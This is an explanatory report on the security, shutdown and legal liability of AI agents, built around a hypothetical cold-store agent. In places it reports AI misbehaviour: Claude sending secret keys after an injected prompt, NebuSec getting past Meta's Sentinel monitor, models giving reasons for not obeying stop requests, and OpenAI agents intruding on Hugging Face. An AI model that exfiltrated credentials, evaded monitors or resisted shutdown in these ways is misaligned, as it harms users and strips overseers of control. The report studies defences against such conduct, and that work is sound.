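The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two fields. One contains the instruction, which the interpreter prevents from depending on anything a tool has returned. The other contains data, which is kept from the receiving agent's planning model. None of the 4,745 attacks across the five models succeeded against it. Multi-CaMeL reduced task success by an average of only 3.2 points more than CaMeL alone. However, the tests used no policies on data, so they don't show how well the system would protect a payment whose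 account number an attacker had changed.

Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a report from its own sub-agent more than it would trust the raw web page. Splitting authority between agents is still worthwhile when the messages between them have a narrow format. A payment agent that accepts only an invoice number and looks up the rest in the supplier register gives an attacker far fewer ways to manipulate it than one that accepts free-form text.

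### Meta's Sentinel

Muse's agent can't override Sentinel, the program that checks its outgoing actions. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent has administrator rights inside its own compartment but not over the rest of the virtual machine, where the safety programs run. Another of these programs uses separate models and classifiers to inspect the text going to and from Muse's main model.

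A reviewer like this can stop an email to someone the user never authorized. It helps less when the action is permitted but the content is wrong, such as an email to the right person with the wrong delivery date. The extra check also adds some delay and blocks some harmless actions by mistake, and Meta hasn't said how common those mistakes are.

People outside Meta have tested Sentinel as part of Muse. Meta first invited selected researchers to attack the agent, then opened its reward programme to everyone at launch, with up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. NebuSec's attack in November got past Sentinel, and TechRadar reports that once the researchers controlled the virtual machine, they could send data out without its restrictions. The published outside work consists of attacks, which reveal particular weaknesses but don't measure what share of harmful actions Sentinel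 stops in ordinary use.

### Human approval

Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a day and its rules refer 5% of them to the manager:

$$200 \times 0.05 = 10 \text{ requests a day}$$

If an agent takes 200 actions a day and 5% of them need a manager's approval, the manager spends ten minutes a day on requests, at a minute each. Approving all 200 actions would take three hours and twenty minutes. Even at 5%, a company with 50 such agents would get 500 requests a day, which would take one person more than a full working day to review.

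The best available figure on how people respond to permission requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users approved about 93% of them. This rate doesn't show how often users approved without scrutiny, because a perfectly careful user would approve 95% of requests if 95% were harmless. Anthropic does say that users paid less attention as they saw more requests. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the whole job, which doesn't help when nobody is watching, such as at the cold store at two in the morning.

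Approval stops a harmful action only if the system refers it to a person and the person notices the problem. If $r$ is the share of harmful actions that the system refers and $c$ is the share of those that the person catches, approval stops $r \times c$ of all harmful actions. Suppose a manager who reviews all 200 requests catches 10% of the harmful ones, while a manager who reviews only ten catches 50% of the harmful ones among them. Reviewing ten stops more harmful actions if those ten include more than 20% of the harmful ones. These catch rates are invented, and measuring real ones would be much more useful than reporting another approval rate.

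The choice of which actions need a person's approval matters a great deal. Meta's executives told Axios that requests for every small action can lead people to approve by reflex. Users of Muse can let it take some steps without asking, but it must always ask before making a purchase. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before its Muse Wonder models take irreversible actions. For its own computer infrastructure, Meta uses language-model classifiers to give each command a risk score, for instance to separate reading data from deleting it, according to the engineering conference @Scale (2026).

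If the agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, the manager can focus on mistakes that nobody can fix later, but the software may not recognize which actions are irreversible. Cancelling a gym booking looks reversible until someone else takes the place. Sending an email usually looks minor, but it can't be undone once the recipient has read it. Saving a new bank account in the notes is easy to undo, but only if somebody notices before the next payment. A better rule for the cold store would refer irreversible actions, first payments to a new account and anything a sequence rule flags to the manager. It would also show the manager where the account number came from.

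Firm limits on what an agent can access can reduce how often it needs to ask for permission. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to the user's workspace and blocked network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. The company also has an automatic mode in which software approves safer actions, but it misses about 17% of the cases where the agent would overstep its authority.

Approval fails when someone has deceived the person who gives it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher got an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like ordinary work but told Claude to send out secret access keys. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request appeared to come from the employee, Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped Claude.

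### Dry runs before a physical command

The harness can test a command in a simulation before sending it to a machine. In Nowaczyk's example, an agent that looks after electric vehicles receives a warning that a battery is overheating. The agent runs a digital twin, a software copy of the vehicle's power system, under the current conditions. If the predicted risk is too high, a supervising program authorizes one narrow command, to run the vehicle at reduced power, and an operator can reverse it. If data are missing or any check fails, the agent sends no command and passes the case to a person.

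At the cold store, the agent might propose skipping the night's defrosting so that the freezer cools faster. If a simulation predicted that ice building up on the coils would let the fish warm by morning, the harness would block the command.

A simulation misses whatever its designers left out or the sensors don't report, such as a door someone has wedged open. The engineers who tested the Mars rover's route in simulation also used photographs from the ground. Building a digital twin costs money and running one takes time, so this check suits a temperature change better than an emergency stop. Nowaczyk's vehicle example is a design, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how many bad commands a dry run would catch.

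### Interlocks at the machine

An interlock works at the machine itself, regardless of why a command was sent. A pressure switch can cut power to the compressor when the refrigerant reaches a dangerous pressure, even if the agent, the manager and the building controller have all ordered the compressor to run. The switch needs no model, network or password, so an attacker can't override it by taking control of the agent. This protection fails if the agent can change the interlock's settings, for example by using its own controller key to edit a temperature limit.

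Interlocks sometimes stop a machine that was working safely, and staff who tire of this may bypass them. They also block only the dangers that an engineer foresaw and could measure. The pressure switch would let the agent hold the freezer at +8 °C all night, because that ruins the fish without endangering the compressor. No interlock on the van protects against a false address either, because driving there is physically safe. To guard against a false address, the owner depends on the token, the caps, the sequence rules and a manager who reads the address before approving it.

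## Can the process be stopped and its actions undone?

Suppose the cold store's manager wakes at 02:10, sees on her phone that the agent has paid €120 to a firm she doesn't recognize, and closes the chat. Closing it changes almost nothing. The payment went out three minutes ago, and the van's driver already has the new address. At 02:20 a timer triggers the harness, which loads the task and calls the model again. Some products, including Muse, are designed to work this way.

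Shutting down the harness would prevent the 02:20 turn, but it wouldn't stop work that has already moved elsewhere.

| What can continue | Where it is | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job | The harness's scheduler or an outside one | Disabling the job itself |
| A sub-agent | Another server, perhaps another company's | Stopping its harness and revoking its key |
| An issued token | With anyone who has a copy | Revocation by the service that issued it, or expiry |
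| A queued payment | The bank or payment service | Cancellation before the bank sends it |
| A command to a machine | The machine's controller | A new command or a local stop switch |

The operator may not know about all of this work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by ASD's ACSC (Australia's cyber security centre) and agencies from four other countries, warns that agents can start tasks and sub-agents that operators don't see. Stopping an agent can even trigger new activity, according to *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test. For instance, a monitoring program might detect that a worker has stopped and start a replacement.

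### When software reports a stop

Work may continue after an operator sees the word "cancelled". *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that a cancellation message shows only that a service accepted the request to cancel or tried to carry it out. MCP's cancellation command has this limit because a remote job may already have passed the point where anyone can interrupt it. Revoking a token stops it from working, but an agent may already have used it to create a second token or to schedule a payment that needs no further check.

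In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, the ready-made packages developers use to build harnesses. The tests used small fixed programs with no model, so a model's choices couldn't affect the result. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. This typically happened when a tool ran on a separate thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the rest) and kept going after the framework stopped waiting for it.

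Time limits had similar gaps in some frameworks. These failures are avoidable, since one framework didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. Each failure usually affects only the action in progress, but that action could be a payment. Khan's cancellation tests show that an action can happen late, but they don't measure how often this occurs in ordinary use.

### A shutdown in order

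Guidance from ASD's ACSC recommends fail-safe defaults and rehearsed incident plans, but it gives no shutdown sequence. The sequence below is based on which parts of the system depend on others.

1. **Halt new decisions.** The operator stops the harness from calling the model and disables its timers and incoming triggers, then does the same for every sub-agent. If the model is still running when its payment key stops working, it may look for another way to pay. The operator keeps the task list and logs, which the later steps need.
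2. **Bring physical equipment to its safe state.** A person or a local controller takes over each machine and checks its condition with a sensor reading. The person should have a separate login that doesn't depend on the agent.
3. **Revoke credentials.** This includes every token the agent passed to a sub-agent. The operator should then test that each service refuses the old key. ASD's ACSC describes a system that checks permission only at start-up, which would let an agent keep acting on an outdated approval.
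4. **Cancel queued work.** The operator asks the bank, the repair firm and the dispatch service to cancel anything that hasn't happened yet. Doing this after revocation prevents a forgotten sub-agent from putting the same work back in the queue.
5. **Reconcile.** The operator compares the agent's log with the bank statement, the booking site and the van's position. The agent's log isn't enough by itself, because an action may have taken effect after the harness stopped recording.

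Revoking an agent's access before ending the operations it has started can leave a machine stuck partway through one. Suppose the wholesaler has given the agent a new key that can start and end a defrost. At 02:00 the agent switches on the heaters that melt ice from the freezer's coils, planning to switch them off at 02:20. The manager revokes the key at 02:10. The controller then rejects the agent's command to end the defrost, so the heaters stay on and the fish thaws. If the controller had its own twenty-minute timer, the heaters would switch off anyway, and it would hardly matter whether the manager revoked the key before or after the defrost ended.

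Halting the harness doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's keys. In that case, the manager should revoke the payment and email keys immediately, since no machine depends on them. She can leave the controller key active for the few minutes it takes someone to get control of the freezer, unless the thief is already using that key to do damage.

### Safe states

Shutting down is safe for some machines and dangerous for others. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that such requirements rarely specify what counts as safe. CISA and its partners say that each infrastructure sector has its own safe states and procedures.

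| System | A reasonable safe state | Danger of an abrupt stop | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | Parked with the brake on | Very little | Refrigeration, if the van is loaded |
| Van on a motorway | Parked away from traffic with its hazard lights on | Another vehicle may hit it | Steering, brakes and sensors until it has parked |
| Payment queue | Unsent payments on hold | Late wages or bills | The record of which payments went out |
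| Chemical process | Depends on the process, often cool and at low pressure | Heat or pressure may build up | Often cooling, stirring and venting |

A van with a human driver needs only a phone call, but a driverless van would have to park itself. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres a second and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It will need

$$\frac{30}{3} = 10\ \text{seconds} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{30^2}{2 \times 3} = 150\ \text{metres}$$

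to stop, plus the time to find a place away from traffic. Software inside the van has to control it throughout, because the agent or its network connection may be the thing that failed.

Holding a payment queue for a few hours is usually safe. It becomes harmful if the queue includes Friday's wages, so somebody has to review the payments before they are due.

In a chemical plant, some reactions keep producing heat after the operator stops adding ingredients. If someone cuts the power, the cooling pump and the stirrer may stop while the reaction continues. Perez points out that an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence. Pressing an agent's emergency button should therefore transfer such a plant to its ordinary control system instead of switching it off. CISA and its partners advise operators to write down in advance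 how they would bypass or replace a failed AI system.

The cold store's freezer also has to keep running under thermostat control, so a "full stop" that cut its power would ruin the stock.

### What can be undone

Shutting down the process prevents later actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. ASD's ACSC advises organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility before deploying it. The table gives common examples of reversal. Rules for reversal vary by country and service, and a dispute or a request to return money can fail.

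| Action | How to reverse it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Email | "Undo" works by delaying the send; after that, the sender can only send a correction | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail |
| Card payment | A refund from the shop or a dispute through the card issuer | For billing errors on US credit cards, 60 days after the issuer sends the statement |
| Bank transfer | Cancellation before the bank sends it; afterwards, a request to return the money | No general right to reverse a completed wire; five banking days for certain errors in US automated (ACH) transfers |
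| Cryptocurrency payment | A voluntary refund from the recipient | No right of reversal after confirmation |
| Deleted data | Recovery from a trash folder or a backup | 30 days in Google Drive's trash; backups vary |
| Physical movement | Another movement back | No fixed limit, but damage remains |

These time limits keep running when nobody is awake. If the agent sends a foolish email at 02:00 and the manager reads it at 08:00, she is almost six hours too late to undo it. The harness could hold each non-urgent email until morning, which would leave a few hours to cancel it. The same delay would be a poor choice for a message to the van's driver.

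A reversal can also do harm if it comes in the wrong order. Suppose the manager discovers that the agent redirected the van without permission and immediately sends the van back. The first freezer is still at −9 °C, so the frozen fish arrives at a store that can't hold it. She should look at why the agent acted before reversing each step, and some unauthorized actions may be worth keeping.

As in the gym case, undoing an action sometimes depends on other people. If the manager cancels the repair visit and another customer takes the seven o'clock appointment, she can't restore the booking by herself.

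### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market while staff tried to work out what was wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the morning's events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

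The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Days earlier, Knight had begun installing new code to replace a function it had stopped using in 2003, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated the old function, so when orders arrived with that switch on, the missed server ran the old function. That function originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest the function, so it now kept buying or selling after the order was filled.

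From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. That is an average of

$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{45 \times 60} \approx 1{,}480\ \text{executions a second}$$

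Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Staff had to notice problems themselves on the firm's main risk screen, which fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then ran the old function too, which made the problem worse. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

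By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

If the trading rate had been steady, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have prevented about 89% of the executions. The main lesson for an agent's operator is to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards, wherever disconnecting is safe. The operator also needs to decide beforehand who may disconnect the agent, since a technician may hesitate to halt a company's whole business on a guess.

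Other parts of the case don't apply to language-model agents. Knight's router followed fixed rules and couldn't look for another route to the market. It also ran only on Knight's servers, so Knight could have cut it off without outside help, but an agent's remaining work may be spread among a bank, a website and a vehicle.

An agent is also slower than Knight's router. If it takes 2 seconds over each decision, it makes 1,350 decisions in 45 minutes, fewer than the number of trades the router completed in an average second. This gives a person more time to react, unless the agent runs many sub-agents or writes a fast program of its own.

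The Knight case also can't show whether a model will obey an instruction to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests this in seven models, using digitally signed stop requests that a model can tell apart from an attacker's, and examines the reasons agents gave for not complying. An operator can also stop the harness, which doesn't depend on the model's obedience.

### Who can stop an agent that spans several companies?

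Each company can usually stop the part of the process that runs through its own systems. The wholesaler can shut down the harness, the bank can block the payment key, the repair firm can close the account on its website, and the van's driver can pull over, but none of them can do all four.

The company that supplies the model has broader control. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that Anthropic can slow, suspend or end an organization's access if the organization breaks its usage policy. Suspending or ending access would stop the cold store's agent from making new decisions with a Claude model, but a harness such as OpenClaw could switch to another company's model. The bank would also continue processing payments it had already received.

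Cutting off a model can affect many people who have done nothing wrong. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access to the public one returned only on 1 July. Any business whose agent depended on that model would have needed another way to run its equipment.

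The target of an agent's actions can sometimes stop them without knowing who is responsible. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before either company knew whose agents they were. A target that stops an intrusion this way protects only itself, and the agents can try other targets until their operator finds them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contract terms under which revoking an agent's authority would also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. The wholesaler then wouldn't have to trace each sub-agent before withdrawing its permission. But a contract can't block a payment by itself, so each service would still have to receive notice of the revocation and check for it before acting.

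The limited evidence on real incidents suggests that stops are uncommon. Perez used two language models to classify reports from a public database of AI incidents, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept. Among cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, those involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving deepfakes or fraud more often lacked someone with clear authority to act. The database contains only reported incidents, so the 80% figure may not hold for AI failures in general.

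Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Until such rules exist, the wholesaler would benefit from keeping its own list of every service the agent uses, the key it holds for each and whom to call outside working hours.

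### A shutdown protocol from 2026

Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, is the most complete tested procedure among these sources. It is meant to establish that an agent's old authority can no longer cause anything new, even at other companies.

1. A central record retires the agent's current authorization number. From then on, nobody can issue new tokens or tasks under that number.
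2. Each outside service installs a fence, a check at the last moment before an action takes effect. It refuses any action that depends on the retired number, including one scheduled earlier.
3. Each service signs a report of what it accepted before its fence was in place and what is still open.
4. A coordinator matches the handovers between services. If the dispatch service sent a request that the repair firm hasn't recorded, the request may still be in transit.
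5. The coordinator reports that the old authority is finished, that it is still active, or that the evidence is insufficient. A service that doesn't answer in time never counts as stopped.

The protocol avoids shutting down every worker the agent has used, because some may also be working for others. Suppose the dispatch company runs one route-planning program for both the wholesaler and a bakery. Shutting it down would also stop the bakery's deliveries. The program can continue if it has separate permission from the bakery and formally switches to that permission, but it can't use the bakery's permission to finish the wholesaler's cancelled work. This requires accurate records, and *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks when the records are incomplete.

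Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, and all ended as they had specified. An action scheduled earlier still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the authority without installing fences. Retiring the authority and installing fences blocked the action in two other runs. The fences also worked after a restart and against an outdated copy of the process.

The results support the central idea that the service carrying out an action also has to check whether the authority behind it is still valid. But the tests involved no outside providers, so they don't show that real banks or dispatch companies could run the protocol together at two in the morning. If a bank offers no way to query or block an accepted payment, the protocol can only report insufficient evidence. It doesn't reverse completed actions or confirm that a machine has physically stopped, so someone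 still has to recover the money and check the freezer.

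## Who is responsible, and which rules apply?

Suppose the wholesaler gives the cold store's agent a new key that can change the freezers' temperatures. One evening the repair firm emails to say it has fitted a part in freezer 2 for €1,800, and that freezer 4, which is empty, can stay at +4 °C until another part arrives. The agent misreads the email. It pays a different supplier with a similar name and sets freezer 2 to +4 °C. By morning, €40,000 worth of fish has thawed. The fish belongs to an importer that rents space in the store.

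Neither US nor EU law treats an AI agent as a legal person that can own or owe money. People and companies therefore have to bear the €41,800 loss, and several of them contributed to it.

| Party | Why it might have to pay | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler, as the agent's user | It gave the agent the keys and had to look after the fish | The agent was defective |
| Agent developer | The harness didn't check the payee or the freezer number | The contract warns of mistakes and limits liability |
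| Model provider | The model misread a clear email | Errors are a known limitation, and another company built the agent |
| Bank | It sent the money | It received a valid instruction |
| Machine operator | The controller accepted +4 °C for a full freezer | An authorized user sent the setting |
| Supplier paid by mistake | It holds money that nobody owed it | Usually weak |

The wholesaler is also the machine operator here, though another company might run the refrigeration under contract.

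The importer will probably claim from the wholesaler first, because the two have a contract. Blaming the agent is unlikely to work. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own false statement about refunds. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Its decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but they seem unlikely to be more lenient with a company whose software moved money and caused fish to thaw.

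The wholesaler can then try to recover the loss from the developer. Many software contracts cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. If the agent costs €100 a month, the cap is €1,200, which is less than 3% of the loss.

Any such claim depends on showing where the mistake began. If the repair firm did write in its email that freezer 2 was empty, the firm made the error. If the model's output was a proposed change to freezer 4 and the harness sent the command to freezer 2, the fault is in the developer's code.

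### Showing which agent acted, and for whom

Websites usually rely on the user-agent string, a short line in which a browser or other program gives its name, to tell what software is visiting. Any program can send any name, so the string is useful only if the program sends its real one.

A signed web request is much harder to fake. It relies on the same kind of digital signature as the payment mandates in Google's AP2. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the process has four steps:

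1. The agent's developer publishes its public key at a known web address.
2. When the agent contacts a site, the harness signs parts of the request, including the site's name and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the key and checks the signature.
4. The site decides whether to admit this developer's agent, and to which pages.

The site can tell from the signature whose agent is calling, but not which customer sent it or what that customer wanted. For that, the site needs a delegated credential that names both the customer and the agent, or a signed mandate like AP2's. Signing also suits agents that run in a company's data centre better than open-source agents on people's own computers, because a developer can't keep a shared key secret in software given to everyone.

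The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by researchers at several universities, found only one that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Support has grown since then, at least among the companies that check signatures. Cloudflare and Akamai, which screen traffic for many websites, can verify them, and Visa uses a similar method in its scheme for shopping agents. Google has been experimenting with signatures for its own web agent. A comparable count for 2026 is hard to find. Merchants that block bots still couldn't tell Meta's Muse from an ordinary bot when it launched in September, so signing isn't yet universal among large developers.

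NIST's work on AI agents is at an early stage. In February 2026 it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents and control what they may do. The paper asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. Neither the initiative nor the paper requires companies to sign anything.

Signatures identify the caller at one service, but the freezer case involves a mailbox, a bank and a controller. Linked logs connect the records from all three through one reference number for the whole job. The harness creates the number when the email arrives and includes it in the payment reference and the command to the controller. An investigator can search each system for that number and compare the email, the model's proposal, the command and the result.

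ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing agents in a trusted registry and refusing any key that isn't in it. They also advise isolating agents so they can't write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete records. They admit that agents' logs can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret. A complete log is still far better than the agent's own account of what it did.

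### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon is suing Perplexity, an AI search company, partly over an AI agent that didn't identify itself. Perplexity's Comet web browser runs on the user's computer and includes an agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it.

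In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had broken a promise to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies agreed on terms. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Amazon says that it requires agents to identify themselves and that other companies comply. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its agent's activity as Google Chrome's. Amazon also says that the agent creates security risks, and that its actions are Perplexity's own because Perplexity's servers direct it.

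Perplexity replies that its computers never enter Amazon's. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser function that fills in a customer's address. The Star's *Amazon sues Perplexity over 'agentic' shopping tool* (2025) reports Perplexity's claim that customers' passwords stay on their own devices. Perplexity also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising revenue, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Amazon has its own shopping assistants, so it has both a commercial and a security interest in the outcome.

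In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* notes that the ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's central finding, that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser communicated with Amazon while Perplexity's servers did not. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

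The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" in these two laws. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for harm its agent causes. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its own customers. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that this could leave Perplexity's users legally exposed. He adds that a company that does more to help its agent could become the one responsible, though how much help that would take is undefined.

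The court's reasoning may not cover agents that run somewhere other than the user's computer. OpenClaw, like Comet, can run on its owner's computer. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's equipment connects to the shop. Under the court's reasoning, an order placed through Comet could count as access by the user, while the same order placed through Muse could count as access by Meta. That distinction is a poor guide to who should pay when an agent orders the wrong goods, though it may make sense in a law about access to computers.

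In September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon meanwhile amended its lawsuit, and at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026), so the case remains undecided.

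### When a bank treats the agent as the customer

Some banks have put technical blocks on agents and added contract terms that set out who pays if an agent gets in anyway. The terms of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo differ on whether customers may use an outside agent, but both treat the agent's instructions as the customer's.

| | Chase | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2027 | 24 November 2026 |
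| May an outside agent log in with the customer's password? | No | Yes, at the customer's risk, though the bank may limit or end access |
| How does the bank treat the agent's instructions? | As the customer's own | As authorized by the customer |
| Who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its instructions? | The customer | The customer |

The dates come from the National Law Review. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, dates Chase's change to 27 October, which may be when the bank published the new text.

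Wells Fargo's terms go further on revocation. According to Realtid, customers must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did so and produce it if the bank asks. They remain liable until they notify the bank. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it, which is a fair reason to require notice. But Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if the customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop and carried on anyway.

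A contract can't remove rights that a law guarantees. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E protect US consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers, and the Act invalidates contract terms that waive this protection. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual limits on a customer's loss at $50 for credit cards, which a separate law covers, and up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers. These limits depend on prompt notice, and a customer who doesn't report an unauthorized bank transfer within 60 days of the statement can lose more.

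How much the new terms change depends on what went wrong.

If a customer's agent makes a mistake, the terms probably change little. Regulation E generally excludes transfers by someone to whom the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds the customer's instructions. It was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, and a court would have to decide whether an AI agent counts as such a person. If a court instead called the agent a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the CFAA, the transfer might be the customer's own. Either way, the customer would probably bear the loss.

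The customer has a stronger case after telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions, because later transfers should then count as unauthorized. Under the Act, the bank must prove in a lawsuit that a transfer was authorized, so Wells Fargo may have trouble shifting that burden to the customer by demanding evidence.

The new terms seem most vulnerable in cases of theft. Suppose a criminal steals the customer's password from the agent's developer, or takes over the agent with a malicious email. The customer never gave the criminal permission to pay anyone. Under the official commentary, a customer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a bank card, doesn't raise the legal limit on the customer's loss. Yet according to Realtid, Citi's new terms make customers responsible even if an AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it. The result isn't certain, because a bank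 could argue that the customer supplied the access the criminal used.

These terms are too new for courts to have settled such questions. IBTimes UK reports that it is unresolved who is responsible when an agent makes an unintended payment. The National Law Review reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but indicated that the law may need clarifying.

Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, so it wouldn't help a US wholesaler. For many business transfers, state law lets the bank and the customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the business often bears the loss from a fraudulent order. A firm that gives an agent its banking password therefore has more reason to worry than a household that does the same, even aside from the larger sums involved.

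The US may still give agents an official way to access bank accounts. An October 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have required banks to share data with customers' authorized representatives for free. A court blocked its enforcement, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. According to the National Law Review, the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. Open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who qualifies as a customer's representative. The answer to the second could determine whether an agent's developer qualifies.

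### The May 2026 guidance

Security agencies have also advised organizations on how far to trust agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC published in May 2026 with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, divides the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, such as an email assistant that can write to anyone's inbox.
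- **Design and configuration:** the system has a weak setup, such as poor separation between the agents that handle support and refunds.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in an unwanted way, for example by disabling security updates to avoid restarting a server.
- **Structure:** an error spreads among connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** the people in charge can't work out which component or decision caused the harm.

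Its procurement example resembles the wrong payment at the cold store. A fictional organization lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save effort, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once. Other agents begin to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can now change contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds, and the logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

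The example also shows the limits of identity checks. A signature on each payment would correctly identify the procurement agent, but an investigator would still need the linked log to find out that the instruction came from the compromised tool.

The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the cold store's agent, which can pay suppliers and spoil a tenant's stock. The wholesaler could still let the agent compare repair firms and draft a payment for the manager.

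This guidance isn't binding, and ignoring it carries no penalty by itself. Its disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice. Its scenarios are invented, and it doesn't measure how much its recommendations reduce losses. But in a negligence case, the importer's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The guidance also advises organizations to define legal accountability for their agents in their own policies, which would at least settle who at the wholesaler must answer the importer's call.

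### EU rules by surface

In the EU, different laws apply to the agent, its mailbox, its bank account and the freezer. The dates below reflect the EU's 2026 decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Part of the case | Main EU law | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Model and agent | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
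| Personal data in the mailbox | General Data Protection Regulation | Since May 2018 |
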